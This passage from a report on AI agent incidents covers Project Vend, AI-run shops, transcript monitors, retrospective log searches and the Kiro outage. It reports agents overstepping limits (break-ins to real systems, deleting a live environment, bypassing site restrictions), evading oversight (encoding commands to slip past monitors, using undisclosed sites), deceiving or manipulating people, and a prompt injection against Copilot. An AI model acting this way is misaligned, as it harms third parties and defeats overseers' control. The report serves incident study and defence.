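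The results for the CEO agent, Seymour Cash, were less encouraging. Anthropic had introduced it partly to stop Claudius from giving money away. It refused more than 100 requests for lenient treatment of customers but approved about eight times as many, or roughly 89% of those it decided. Under its management, refunds tripled and store credits doubled. Both cost the shop the full price of an item, while a discount costs only part of it. A supervisor who tracked only discounts would have thought the new manager was succeeding. Anthropic concluded that the business may have become profitable in spite of the CEO.

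Seymour Cash, the CEO agent, and Claudius ran on the same underlying model, and Anthropic thinks this is why they shared many blind spots. Left alone overnight, they sometimes drifted from business into long exchanges about "eternal transcendence". Seymour Cash also made mistakes. In one message, it reported revenue of $2,649.20 against a quarterly target of $15,000 and gave the remaining gap as $12,287.25, about $64 too low. The merchandise agent worked better, and Anthropic thinks this was partly because it had a clearly separate job. One shop is limited evidence about how to organise agents, but it suggests that a second agent built on the same model should not count as an independent check.

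Both agents missed a legal problem that a person caught. An engineer asked for a contract to buy onions in January at a price fixed in advance, and Seymour Cash drew up terms for 400 pounds at $0.65 a pound. Seymour Cash cancelled the plan after another employee told the agents that a 1958 US law bans trading in onion futures. Separately, when an employee reported shoplifting, Claudius tried to hire that employee as a security officer, although it had no authority to employ anyone and the $10 hourly wage it offered was below California's minimum.

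Claudius also accepted claims about authority without evidence. During a vote on a name for the CEO agent, one employee said that their whole part of the organisation had voted for "Big Dawg", a name suggested by their colleague Mihir, and then proposed changing it to "Big Mihir". Claudius announced that Mihir had been elected the actual chief executive of the business, and the people running the project had to reverse this. Better tools for pricing stock would not have helped, because the agent had no reliable way to check who had the authority to make which decisions.

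### The Wall Street Journal's newsroom

As Anthropic's employees lost interest in tricking Claudius, the company handed it to reporters at the *Wall Street Journal*, who tried the setups from both phases. Neatorama's *Can AI Run a Business?* (2025) describes a simple machine that relied on customers' honesty and needed a person to stock it. According to Briefly's *Anthropic's Advanced New AI Tries to Run Vending Machine, Goes Bankrupt*, Claudius started with $1,000 and could later place orders of up to $80 without approval.

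Claudius at first refused inappropriate requests. Then the *Journal* opened the Slack channel to about 70 journalists. One of them, the investigative reporter Katherine Long, persuaded Claudius over some 140 messages to hold an "Ultra-Capitalist Free-For-All". Within days, according to the *Journal*'s article as quoted in NextDraft's *Bottom of the News*, the agent had given away nearly all its stock, including a PlayStation 5 that staff had talked it into buying for "marketing purposes". It also ordered a live fish and offered to buy stun guns and cigarettes. The newspaper put the loss at hundreds of dollars.

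A PlayStation 5 costs several times the $80 limit, so that order should have gone to a person first. If it did, the approval step did not prevent a purchase that made no business sense. The newsroom trial also limits what we can conclude from the better results in Anthropic's office. Claudius had become much better at dealing with customers who wanted to buy something at a fair price, but Anthropic acknowledged that the model's eagerness to please still left it open to exploitation. Its early refusals in the newsroom alone would have been a poor basis for widening its permissions.

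### A shop and a café in 2026

By spring 2026, Andon Labs considered vending machines "too easy" for the newest models, according to a launch post quoted in FeedBagel's *Andon Labs Gives AI Control of San Francisco Retail Store*. The company signed a three-year lease on a shop in San Francisco and told an agent named Luna, running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, to open a store there and make a profit. Stan (2026) reports in *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* that Luna had $100,000, a corporate card, internet access, email, a phone line and security cameras. Luna chose the stock, set prices and hired staff, but SFist (2026) reported that it forgot to schedule anyone to work on opening day. It also chose not to tell some job candidates that it was an AI when it judged that telling them would hurt hiring, according to daily.dev's *We gave an AI a 3 year retail lease in SF*.

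Five months later the $100,000 had shrunk to $60,000. SFGate, in a report reproduced in Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026), found that revenue was far below the cost of running the model. The founders had not expected the shop to be lucrative, so the loss alone does not tell us much about the agent. What happened to its attendance policy is more informative:

1. Luna wrote an attendance policy for the staff.
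2. It then lost track of the policy. Employment Practices Solutions' *What Happens When AI is in Charge?* (2026), summarising a report in *Time*, explains that the employee handbook had "disappeared" from its working memory.
3. One employee came late to 17 of 23 shifts. Over several months Luna gave warnings and arranged extra training, but took no action on the contract.
4. Andon Labs stepped in and asked Luna to search its memory for its own rules and assess the employee against them.
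5. Luna first suggested a formal warning. It recommended dismissal only after more guidance, as MENA Startup Digest's *Andon Labs AI Agent Recommends First Employee Firing at San Francisco Store* reported.
6. People at Andon Labs reviewed the recommendation and carried it out.

In the case that headlines in August described as an AI firing a human, people noticed the problem, directed the agent to the rule and made the final decision. Lukas Petersson, a co-founder of Andon Labs, thought a human boss would probably have dismissed the worker much sooner. Andon Labs formally employs all the staff and guarantees their pay, so a mistaken recommendation could not by itself have made anyone lose their job.

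Accounts differ on how much Luna decides alone. Andon Market's *On Running a Real Business*, a post written in Luna's name, reports that Luna makes dozens of decisions a day, most without human input, and refers broken tools and strategic questions to a human "Board". SFGate's reporter concluded that people still had to rubber-stamp its decisions. A clerk told *IEEE Spectrum* that it was almost as if he ran the store alongside an AI with a checklist. He sometimes ignored Luna's instructions to check something in the back because he did not want to leave the shop floor unattended. Luna also kept asking staff to remove a loose coaster that was really a built-in electrical cover. Because the staff's judgement hides some of Luna's errors, the shop's results do not show how Luna would do without it.

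Andon Labs' café in Stockholm opened on 18 April 2026, managed by an agent called Mona, which runs on Google's Gemini. Mona handled suppliers, prices, hiring and food permits while human baristas made the coffee. In the first week it ordered 120 eggs for a café with no stove. It suggested cooking them in a high-speed oven, but the staff warned that the eggs would probably explode. Willison (2026), in *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm*, quotes Andon Labs as saying that Mona also bought 22.5 kg of canned tomatoes for fresh sandwiches, and that the baristas displayed its odder purchases on a "Hall of Shame" shelf.

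How well the café seemed to be doing depended on when the report was written. PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* (2026) appeared in mid-May, about a month after the opening. Daily Sabah's *Meet Mona* (2026) reported more than $5,700 in sales since mid-April, but less than $5,000 left of the original budget. Tuutti's *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can't turn a profit* (2026) reported that by November customers made fewer than ten purchases on most days, and that on many of those days the cost of running the model matched or exceeded the takings. The early customers may have come partly out of curiosity, which would make the first weeks a poor guide to later business.

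### Why the failures needed time and real customers

The usual arithmetic for rare failures assumes that one run does not affect the next, which is not true in a shop. If each message to the agent had an independent 1% chance of winning a concession, a test with one message would almost always find nothing, while 140 messages would win at least one concession about three times in four. Real customers can succeed sooner, because they see which argument the agent gave way to and build on it. Customers who share a Slack channel can also learn from each other's attempts.

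Concessions then became precedents, because once Claudius had given one person a discount code, others could cite it, and refusing them would have meant treating customers unequally. A concession can also stay in the agent's notes or the conversation, where the model may treat it as normal practice, much as earlier approvals misled Claude Code's automated reviewer. Anthropic did not measure how much of the discounting came from precedent and how much from the model's readiness to agree with whoever was asking.

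Memory is the other reason that time matters. Talking to Claudius about its discounts did not change the underlying model, so a correction lasted only if it reached the agent's notes or instructions and the agent consulted them at the right moment. Claudius's return to discount codes and Luna's forgotten attendance policy look alike in this respect, although they happened more than a year apart and involved different models. Such cases fit Wang and colleagues' category of accumulated behavioural drift. In these trials, the drift could come entirely from the growing record of past exchanges and from what customers had learned to ask for, without any change in the model itself.

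A long simulation such as Vending-Bench can expose poor stock control or a forgotten plan. It is less likely to include a rigged vote or an onion contract, because someone has to think of them first, as customers did in Project Vend. People who supervise an agent over a long period need to look at totals and trends as well as single actions. Any one refund from Seymour Cash might have seemed reasonable, and the problem became visible only when Anthropic counted them.

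### How far the results apply elsewhere

There were only a handful of trials, each with its own model, tools and customers, so chance may explain some of the differences between them. The trials involved small sums, and people controlled most of the spending in Anthropic's office. A company whose agent manages larger purchases would have more to lose, but also more reason to add the controls that Anthropic left out.

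The customers were also unusual. Anthropic's employees and the *Journal*'s reporters enjoyed making the agent fail, and few customers of an ordinary shop would send it 140 messages. The trials therefore probably overstate how often customers would manipulate such an agent. They may understate the harm it would do, because the reporters wanted a good story rather than the money a fraudster would want.

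Newer models have replaced those that ran the vending machines. Andon Labs has said that the task had become too easy, which suggests that some of the pricing errors would no longer occur, but the company has an interest in agents that work alone. Y Combinator's *Andon Labs*, a profile of the company by its investor, includes the line "Safety from humans in the loop is a mirage." In September 2026 Andon Labs opened a waiting list for Pion, a product that lets other people hand their businesses to agents with access to email, phone and banking.

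## How do organisations find out what their agents did?

In the shop trials, a few people could follow a few agents closely enough to count their refunds. A company whose staff start thousands of runs a day cannot do that. It depends on complaints, staff reports, software that reads transcripts, later searches of stored records, and outsiders. It may learn of a failure within hours or only after months.

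| Event | When it happened | When it came to light | How |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion of PocketOS's live database | 24 April 2026 | Within about a day | The customer's business stopped working |
| Earliest of three break-ins during Anthropic's cybersecurity tests | April 2026 | 24 July | Anthropic searched old transcripts |
| A fourth break-in during such a test | January 2026 | August | Staff were collecting transcripts for an outside evaluator |
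| False tip sent to a Philadelphia police website | 18 July 2026 | Police learned of it on 7 October | Anthropic told them |

### Users' complaints and refused approvals

Users sometimes notice failures that a supplier's own alarms miss, especially when the failure breaks something they need. In November 2025, OpenAI split a large internal service into smaller ones, and a wrong setting made one of them drop audit logs, the records of activity in customers' accounts. According to OpenAI's status page, a second fault had disrupted its monitoring of those logs, and it had no alert for a fall in their number. Missing records looked the same as a quiet period for about three months, until customers reported the gap and OpenAI opened an incident on 19 February 2026.

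But users complain only about what they can see. A user whose agent has finished the job has no reason to check whether it searched for a colleague's access token on the way. If the agent harms a stranger, the user may never hear of it, and the stranger may not know that an agent was involved or whose it was. A complaint is also hard to investigate unless the company can match it to a run. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) notes that people who report a problem to OpenAI can include the conversation's ID, which lets the company find the logs.

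When a user refuses an approval prompt, the harness can store the proposed action with the refusal, which can capture a near miss without anyone writing a report. Refusals are harder to interpret than to collect, because people probably refuse many actions for harmless reasons, such as preferring another approach. A company that counted every refusal as a near miss would greatly overstate the danger. It could ask the user whether the action was unsafe or merely unwanted, though each extra question makes the prompts more tiresome. If a user approves a harmful action without reading it, the stored record looks the same as for any other approval.

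### Staff reports and internal logs

Employees who use agents can explain what they meant by a request, which a transcript often doesn't show. Anthropic's internal log of agent incidents was useful for this reason, since the company could compare "cancel my job" with the job the person had in mind. Such a log depends on someone noticing a problem, thinking it worth reporting and knowing where to send it. OpenAI did not set up its new internal process for reporting safety issues until September 2026, according to *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026).

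Outsiders cannot usually see these logs. Ezell and colleagues point out that developers have the most information about their own agents but little incentive to share some of what they find, and may not use the best methods for analysing causes. Knowledge of an incident can also stay with the people who first learn of it. Nolan (2026) describes OpenAI employees who had known for weeks that the company's agents had taken over a German wiki. OpenAI confirmed the incident only after Reuters reported it.

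### Automated monitoring of transcripts

An automated monitor is a model that reads agents' transcripts and flags suspicious ones for people to examine. Unlike an automated reviewer, it usually works after the agent has acted.

OpenAI described its monitor for internal coding agents in March 2026. The monitor, then running on GPT-5.4 Thinking, received everything the agent had seen and done, including its written reasoning. It covered 99.9% of internal coding traffic. The rest came mainly from custom or local set-ups, which may well differ from the runs the monitor covered. More serious cases went to a person within 30 minutes. This delay is short compared with the months in the table, but far too long to have stopped the PocketOS deletion. SecurityBrief New Zealand notes that a shorter delay could eventually allow checks before the agent acts.

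Over five months, the system read tens of millions of runs. About 1,000 conversations set off moderate alerts, and no real conversation reached the highest severity level, which OpenAI reserves for rare problems such as coherent scheming. If each conversation counts as one run, that is fewer than one moderate alert per 10,000 runs. Many of the alerts came from OpenAI's deliberate tests, so this figure is not an incident rate.

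The behaviour the monitor found included encoding commands in ways that could evade monitoring, calling other copies of the model to get around a restriction, and trying to upload files to the public internet. Some agents also wrote instructions meant to manipulate their user. One agent, after being asked "What is the time" hundreds of times, began to answer with instructions to delete login keys. OpenAI thought this looked more like extreme confusion than a serious attack. In general, the company attributed the behaviour to overeagerness to complete the task, and had found no real case of sabotage or scheming.

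The monitor also flagged every case that employees had reported through other channels, and found more. This result is more reassuring the more cases employees had reported. If they had reported five, a monitor that misses a quarter of all bad runs would still catch all of them about 24% of the time. If they had reported ten, it would catch them all about 6% of the time.

Ecologists use overlaps of this kind to estimate how many animals two separate surveys both missed. If the monitor finds *a* genuine cases, staff report *b*, and *c* cases appear in both lists, the estimated total is

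*a* × *b* / *c*

With 60 cases from the monitor, 10 from staff and 8 on both lists, the estimated total is 75. The lists contain 62 different cases, so about 13 would have escaped both. If the monitor has found every case that staff reported, *c* equals *b* and the estimated number of missed cases is zero. But the formula assumes that a case's chance of appearing on one list is unrelated to its chance of appearing on the other. Employees tend to notice blatant failures, which are probably also the easiest for a monitor to catch, so the overlap is weak evidence about subtle failures.

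In September 2026, Anthropic reported how its monitors would have handled the three break-ins it had disclosed in July. Its new live monitors, which can block an action, reliably caught this kind of behaviour. The automated reviewer in Claude Code would have blocked two of the three break-ins. A new monitor that reads the agent's reasoning afterwards would have missed the case that worried Anthropic most, because the agent kept writing that it was in a simulation and the monitor treated this as true. Reading the reasoning gives a monitor more evidence, but the agent's justifications can also mislead it. A company could run a second monitor that sees only the actions and their results, and look closely at runs where the two disagree.

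Monitoring also has to cover the right runs. Anthropic was already monitoring its internal coding agents by April, but *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (Anthropic, 2026) acknowledges that this monitoring had missed evaluations, especially those run by outside partners. The company watched some high-risk evaluations live but generally reviewed only a sample of transcripts afterwards. Six of the runs that Anthropic searched in July involved a break-in. A random 1% sample of the searched runs would have had about a 6% chance of including at least one of those six, and a 10% sample about a 47% chance.

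### Searching old transcripts

In a retrospective search, investigators check stored transcripts for something nobody was looking for when the agents ran. On 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic began searching for break-ins by checking whether Claude had reached the internet from tests that should have had no connection. Anthropic had found all three incidents by the next day, but the earliest was already about three months old because nobody had looked before.

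Anthropic had relied on an AI agent for the quick search, and it missed a set of transcripts from tests that also had internet access. Staff found them in August while gathering material for METR, which had agreed to investigate independently. The transcripts contained the fourth incident, which was then about seven months old.

Anthropic then widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts, including those from its team that tests models for dangerous abilities, from many evaluations unrelated to cybersecurity, and from training runs. A first scan for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, picked out 9.2 million transcripts (about 2%), which Claude then reviewed. The search found the same four incidents and no others as severe.

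Scanning in two stages makes a search of this size affordable, but anything the first scan misses never reaches the second. Finding the four known cases again was a useful check, though the scan's designers already knew what those cases looked like. The search also concentrated on internet access, so it might have missed an agent that deleted a colleague's files without going online. We also can't infer much about customers from the result, because the kinds of transcript Anthropic listed came from its own testing and training.

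Few organisations could search on this scale. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* argues that legal duties to report an incident begin when a company knows about it, and that finding out can be very expensive. A company that never searches may therefore have no duty to report.

OpenAI's search took longer. Two people briefed on the matter told Reuters that the company was still trying to establish everything its agents had done, two months after disclosing that they had hacked Hugging Face, a platform for AI models and datasets (Seetharaman, Satter and Horwitz, *OpenAI works to understand full scope of agent activity*, 25 September 2026). That same day, OpenAI said that its agents had leaked 53 images from ChatGPT users. It declined to say when the agents had posted them or whether they showed identifiable people. The Chinese financial news agency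 财联社 added that the number of problems was still rising as OpenAI worked through its internal logs, and that the review would probably take months (*OpenAI据悉仍在调查其AI智能体的异常活动范围*, 2026).

All of this depends on someone having kept the transcripts. When Ezell and colleagues wrote in 2025, Anthropic stored inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years if it detected a violation of its usage policies. Anthropic and OpenAI also had agreements with some approved customers to store nothing by default. If the April break-in had happened in an ordinary customer's session under the 30-day rule, the transcript would have been deleted by July. Keeping everything forever would create privacy risks and storage costs, so Ezell and colleagues suggest a default period that companies can extend when an investigation needs it. They also suggest keeping logs longer where failures are more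 likely or could do more damage, such as when an agent can make purchases from a user's account.

### What outsiders notice

Outsiders sometimes know more about what an agent did than the company that built it. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) concerns a test run by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. In 9 of 43 runs, Claude Mythos 5 took actions beyond the test's intended scope, affecting real people and organisations. The institute had deliberately allowed internet access, as was its standard practice at the time. Because it was running the test, it was well placed to notice these actions, and it published its findings on 4 August.

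Outside researchers can also find traces that agents leave in public. Reuters' *Open AI's rogue agents used more sites than known* (2026) reported that six independent investigations had found OpenAI's agents using more than ten previously undisclosed websites for unauthorised communications. The activity did not amount to hacking, but it was broader than earlier reports had suggested. Outside researchers cannot, however, see an agent misusing a password inside a private system.

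The people an agent affects are much less likely to notice. Anthropic could reach two of the three organisations in its July disclosure, and neither had detected the break-in. Philadelphia's police did not notice the false tip they received from an Anthropic model either. Associated Press' *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that Anthropic had told the small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, to make up example tasks for randomly selected web pages and carry them out. One page belonged to a police site about unsolved murders, and on 18 July the model filled in the site's form, indicating that it might have information about a case.

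The police learned of this from Anthropic 81 days later. They then found the tip in the website's records, marked as spam and never forwarded. The spam filter kept detectives from following a false lead, but it also removed the best chance that someone outside Anthropic would notice the problem and complain.

The police tip was one of several cases Anthropic made public in October, which also included the misuse of other real websites. The company attributed most of them to "persistence", meaning that Claude worked around a restriction when it could not complete a task as given. Anthropic notified the government agencies involved, briefed the White House and began changing Claude's training to make such behaviour less likely. It also cut off live web access for its internal evaluations (Southern, 2026, *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*).

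Anthropic withheld the organisations' names and some details of each case, partly at the organisations' request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. Readers therefore cannot check whether the impact was as small as Anthropic judged.

### Public incident databases

Public databases collect failures from many companies, which allowed Wang and colleagues to assemble 695 of them. But the databases contain only what somebody has published or volunteered. Ezell and colleagues note that the AI Incident Database and the OECD's incident monitor take their cases from news articles, so an event can appear only if a journalist learns of it and finds it newsworthy.

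The entries also contain little information about causes. They generally record details such as the sector, the type of harm and whether the system was in development or in use, but not the agent's logs, set-up details or tools. Ezell and colleagues take an example from Paeth and colleagues, who compared two accidents involving the same kind of self-driving vehicle. In one, the vehicle had to deal with unexpected braking, and in the other it misidentified a stop sign. A database could record both as collisions with similar injuries and the same technical cause, even though an engineer would need to fix different things.

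Security researchers found that an email containing hidden instructions could make Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant, reveal private data. The public advisories don't show whether the model mistook the instructions for its user's request or recognised that they came from someone else and followed them anyway. Microsoft fixed the weakness, but outsiders cannot judge whether the fix dealt with the cause without seeing the logs.

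### What an incident record should contain

Ezell and colleagues borrow from the investigation of accidents in fields such as aviation, where investigators look for a chain of causes instead of stopping at the last mistake. They group the causes of agent incidents under three headings:

- **System factors** come with the agent wherever anyone uses it: its training data and feedback, the training method, the developer's standing instructions, and the harness (which they call scaffolding).
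- **Contextual factors** belong to the particular job: how the user defined the task, which tools the agent had, and what information it received.
- **Cognitive errors** are visible faults in how the agent handled the job. It may have overlooked something, misunderstood it, chosen badly or carried out a good choice incorrectly. The term does not imply that the agent thinks as a person does.

Investigators need different information to test each kind of explanation. The activity log should record the inputs and outputs of every component, including filters and other models, and when each occurred. The user's request and the material the agent read can reveal contextual factors. The model's reasoning and actions can help with all three kinds. System documentation identifies the exact version of the model and lists recent changes, so investigators can check whether an update introduced the fault.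 Tool information covers what each tool could do, how the agent got access to it, what state it was in and which errors it returned. Ezell and colleagues propose leaving sensitive details out of the initial report but having companies keep them for investigators who ask.

Suppose a letting agency uses an agent to look after its tenants' accounts. On 3 March, the office manager asks it to chase late payers, and it sends reminders to many people who have already paid. A record of this invented incident might look like this:

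| Part of the record | Entry |
|---|---|
| What happened | At 16:05 on 3 March, the agent emailed rent reminders to 64 tenants. Of these, 41 had already paid. |
| How it came to light | A tenant complained at 09:10 the next day, about 17 hours later. The monitor had not flagged the run. |
| Near miss in the same run | The agent asked for approval to add a £25 late fee to all 64 accounts. The manager refused because the agency charges no fees in the first week of a month. |
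| Activity log: request | "Chase everyone who's behind on February rent." |
| Activity log: what the model received | A table of 64 unpaid accounts, with no date |
| Activity log: reasoning and actions | The reasoning treats the table as up to date. The agent then sends 64 emails and requests the fees. |
| System documentation | Model name and version. A harness update on 1 March: to save space, the harness now passes on only the table from a tool's result and discards any text around it. |
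| Tool information | The accounting tool can read payments and add fees. Its own log shows that the result ended with the line "Bank data last updated 24 February". |
| Still unknown | Whether the harness has discarded other warnings since 1 March |

The bank data was out of date, which was a contextual factor, and the harness discarded the warning, which was a system factor. A newspaper would probably report that an AI had wrongly accused tenants of not paying. The manager might tell the agent to pay more attention to warnings, but that would change nothing because the warning never reached the model. One could still criticise the agent for not checking how recent the data was, but that is a lesser fault than ignoring a warning it had received.

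The agency could not have worked this out from either log alone. Its own log contains an ordinary table of unpaid accounts, and the accounting company's log shows a warning correctly sent. *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024) recommends that both sides keep logs, because the deployer's are better for understanding how a tool affects the agent's behaviour and the tool provider's are better for understanding the effects of the tool itself.

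Investigators should treat the agent's reasoning as evidence to test. In July, Anthropic wrote, based on its models' stated reasoning, that they had attacked real systems because they believed the systems were part of a simulation. By September it had changed its view and regretted making such strong claims on that basis. Its researchers had restarted Mythos 5 from particular points in the transcript and edited the evidence it saw. Making it clearer that the systems were real did not meaningfully change what the model did, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic could run this experiment because it still had the full transcript and the same model. A company that had kept only a summary could not have tested the agent's explanation this way.

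### Why the number of reports can mislead

The number of recorded incidents depends on how many runs there are (*N*), what share of them go wrong (*p*), and what share of the failures somebody detects and records (*d*):

recorded incidents ≈ *N* × *p* × *d*

Suppose a company detects 10% of its agents' failures in spring and records 10 incidents. By autumn, a new monitor has raised the detection rate to 40%, and the company records 30. Recorded incidents have tripled, but actual failures have fallen from about 100 to 75. If the company also ran twice as many agents in autumn, the failure rate per run has dropped by more than 60%. Someone who saw only the incident counts would conclude that the agents had become more dangerous, and a manager judged by those counts would have a reason to switch off the monitor.

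OpenAI disclosed six agent incidents in September 2026, but that count is hard to interpret. According to *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue* (Forlini, 2026), they were the first under a new disclosure framework, so there is no earlier figure for comparison. A larger number under the same framework next year could mean worse agents, more agents or more thorough reporting.

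The share of failures detected also varies greatly by type. It is close to 100% when an agent deletes a live database. It may be close to zero when an agent puts a wrong figure in a report that nobody checks, or reads a password it never uses. Near misses are also easy to overlook. If a command fails because a server is down, the user sees an error message and tries again, and nobody asks what the command would have done. Aviation and healthcare have formal systems for reporting near misses as well as accidents. Where no such system exists for agents, a collection of incidents will contain mostly obvious failures and point towards the controls that would have prevented them.

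A company can estimate what share of failures its monitor catches by planting staged failures among real transcripts and counting how many the monitor flags. This works only for kinds of failure that someone has thought of. Reading a random sample of the transcripts that the monitor passed could reveal others, but for a failure as rare as the July break-ins, the company would have to read about 70,000 transcripts to have a 95% chance of finding at least one case.

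Delay also distorts the record because the most recent months in any list of failures tend to look safest, as investigators have had the least time to find what went wrong in them. At the end of July 2026, Anthropic's list of break-ins contained none from January, but by September it contained one from that month. If each entry gives both the date of the failure and the date of its discovery, readers can at least see how long discoveries usually take and how much of the latest period is still likely to be missing.

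## Why do warnings not always change practice?

An organisation can discover an agent failure quickly and still let it happen again. Someone has to notice the first sign and report it. The report has to reach a person who understands it and has the authority to act, that person has to change something, and somebody has to check that the change works. Cases from earlier sections show how each step can fail:

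| Step | How it failed |
|---|---|
| Someone notices | Missing audit logs at OpenAI looked like a quiet period, and about three months passed before customers complained. |
| Someone reports it | OpenAI employees knew for weeks that agents had taken over a German wiki, but the company confirmed it only after a news report. |
| The right person understands it | A customer pointed out to Claudius, the shop agent, that its $3 Coke Zero was free in the next fridge. No person heard the complaint, and the price stayed. |
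| Someone makes a change | Jason Lemkin warned Replit's agent eleven times in capital letters, but its access to the live database stayed the same. |
| Someone checks the change | Claudius announced the end of its discount codes and was offering them again within days. |

Small losses at each step add up. If each of the five steps succeeds 80% of the time, independently of the others, only about a third of warnings (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33) lead to a change that someone has checked. Making one step perfect raises this to about 41%, so a company that only improves its monitor may gain less than it expects.

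People often need to know about earlier warning signs to understand a new one. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*, one OpenAI team saw troubling agent behaviour about a month before a monitoring alert on 27 June 2026, and the staff who handled the alert decided the test could continue. OpenAI later acknowledged that some early signals could have led to an earlier response.

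*When AI Fails, What's Next?* (Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues, 2026) uses the engineer Nancy Leveson's model of accidents to explain why such gaps are dangerous. In Leveson's model, limits pass down from regulators to managers to operators, and information about operations passes back up. Accidents occur when a limit is missing or unenforced, or when the information is missing, wrong or late. For example, a manager who never hears that agents have been skipping a check has no reason to tighten it.

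Warnings are more likely to reach the right person if the organisation has decided in advance who that is. According to the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), the EU's voluntary code for companies that make general-purpose AI models requires them to assign four responsibilities: risk oversight, risk ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. Roughly, senior management supervises everyone involved, somebody manages each risk, others help and keep watch, and somebody independent checks that the measures work. The code also requires enough staff, money, information and computing power for these jobs. But these arrangements don't help if the employee who sees the first sign of a problem doesn't know whom to contact.

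### The Kiro outage

In mid-December 2025, an AI agent attempting a repair took down part of AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing business, for about 13 hours. The outage affected Cost Explorer, which customers use to track their AWS spending, in one region in mainland China. Engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, make changes, and it chose to "delete and recreate the environment". Four people familiar with the matter gave this account to the *Financial Times*, and GeekWire summarised it. Wang and colleagues describe Kiro as having an engineer's access, which let it skip the usual two-person sign-off.

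Tom's Hardware's *AWS outages caused by AI coding bot blunder, report claims* quotes a senior AWS employee who knew of at least two such outages. The employee said engineers had let the AI resolve an issue without human intervention, and called the outages "small but entirely foreseeable".

In an unusually sharp published reply, Amazon attributed the outage to user error, specifically a misconfigured role (a set of permissions), and argued that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or a manual change. It pointed out that the outage affected a single service in one of its 39 regions and that no customer had asked about it.

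Amazon also called the claim that a second event had affected AWS "entirely false". A spokesperson then told GeekWire that this event had happened elsewhere in Amazon, so the remaining dispute was about which part of the company it had affected. Whether the two events had the same cause matters more for preventing a third outage, but that isn't clear from the public accounts.

Amazon and the employees both had reasons to present events in their own favor. Amazon sells AI agents to AWS customers. The employees spoke anonymously, and Gizmodo reports that Amazon had steered its engineers towards Kiro and away from outside tools they preferred.

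### Why "user error" and "agent error" lead to different remedies

Amazon told the *Financial Times* that the outage was "a user access control issue, not an AI autonomy issue". But Cost Explorer would probably have stayed up if the access role had been more restrictive or if the agent had not chosen to delete a live environment.

Someone who calls this user error will look at how engineers get access, who checks that access and what training they receive. Someone who calls it agent error will look at the model's training, at blocks on destructive commands, or at whether the agent should have to ask before deleting anything. If the problem was that engineers left the agent to work alone, the remedy might be to have a person read its plan first.

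A rough calculation shows why it is worth working on more than one cause:

expected outages ≈ runs × share of runs with too much access × chance that such a run destroys something

Suppose a company has 100,000 agent runs a year, 2% of them have too much access, and 1 in 1,000 of those causes an outage by deleting something important. The company can expect two outages a year. Halving the share of runs with too much access would reduce this to one, as would making the agent half as likely to delete something important. Doing both would reduce it to one every two years. If the number of runs then quadrupled, the company would be back to two outages a year.

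Amazon's published remedy included mandatory peer review for production access, which means a colleague has to check access to live systems. It also added other safeguards but did not describe them. Peer review should help with careless people as well as agents. But a colleague who approves access may not see what the agent later does with it, and Amazon's post mentioned no change to Kiro itself. Amazon was right that a person with the same role could have caused the same outage. To judge whether the agent made the outage more likely, we would also need to know how often engineers with that role delete a live environment, and Amazon gave no figure for this.

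A similar argument followed in March 2026, when four serious incidents hit Amazon's shopping website in a week. One kept customers from checking out or seeing their account details and prices for six hours. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) cites a *Financial Times* report that an internal document for a meeting about the outages had listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a pattern of incidents since the third quarter of 2025. Somebody deleted that reference before the meeting. In a note to staff, senior vice president Dave Treadwell wrote that safeguards for generative AI were not yet fully established, and promised "controlled friction" for changes to the most critical parts of the shop.

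Amazon replied that only one of the incidents involved AI tools, and none involved AI-written code. In that incident, an engineer followed bad advice that an AI tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. The company updated its guidance to staff and denied introducing new approval requirements for engineers who use AI.

The deletion may have corrected a mistake, since Amazon maintains that AI played only a small part, or it may have removed a warning before the people at the meeting could discuss it. Outsiders cannot tell which. A review can avoid this problem by keeping a disputed cause in the document, with the evidence for and against it, so that people can return to it if a similar incident occurs.

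### How a known fault becomes normal

The sociologist Diane Vaughan studied why NASA launched the space shuttle *Challenger* in January 1986 despite years of evidence of a fault in the O-rings, the rubber seals that closed the joints in its booster rockets. The design assumed that hot gas would not damage these seals, but engineers found a damaged one after the second shuttle flight, in 1981. They analysed the damage and decided that the seal still had enough safety margin, so flights continued. More damage followed, and each time the engineers accepted a little more of it.

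Vaughan's *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996) uses the term "normalisation of deviance" for the way people gradually come to accept something that their own original standard would have ruled out. In Vaughan's account, the engineers and managers were mostly following NASA's procedures and did not think they were gambling. The night before the launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, recommended waiting for warmer weather. NASA managers challenged the recommendation, and Thiokol's management withdrew it. *Challenger* broke apart 73 seconds after lift-off, killing all seven people on board.

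The presidential commission that investigated the Challenger accident found that people had looked for a link between temperature and O-ring damage only among the flights with damage. The link was unclear in those flights, but became much clearer when the commission included the undamaged ones. Only 4 of the 21 launches at 61°F (16°C) or above had shown heat damage, while every colder launch had. Organisations that study only the agent runs that went wrong can miss a pattern in the same way.

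People who work with agents have many chances to get used to a risk. Each time an agent with too much access finishes its work without trouble, the access seems safer and removing it seems like a nuisance. The AWS employee's use of the word "foreseeable" suggests that some Amazon staff had recognised a risk before the outage, but one remark is not enough to establish that the company had come to regard the risk as normal.

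Vaughan's idea needs some adjustment for AI agents, because NASA flew much the same joint each time, whereas the maker of an agent can replace the model overnight. Last month's uneventful runs may therefore be weak evidence about today's agent, and a customer's exception can become more dangerous even if the customer changes nothing. An update may also fix the original problem, leaving the customer with a restriction it no longer needs. If the customer records the model version and the reason for each exception, it can at least identify which decisions to review after an update.

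### Looking for causes before blame

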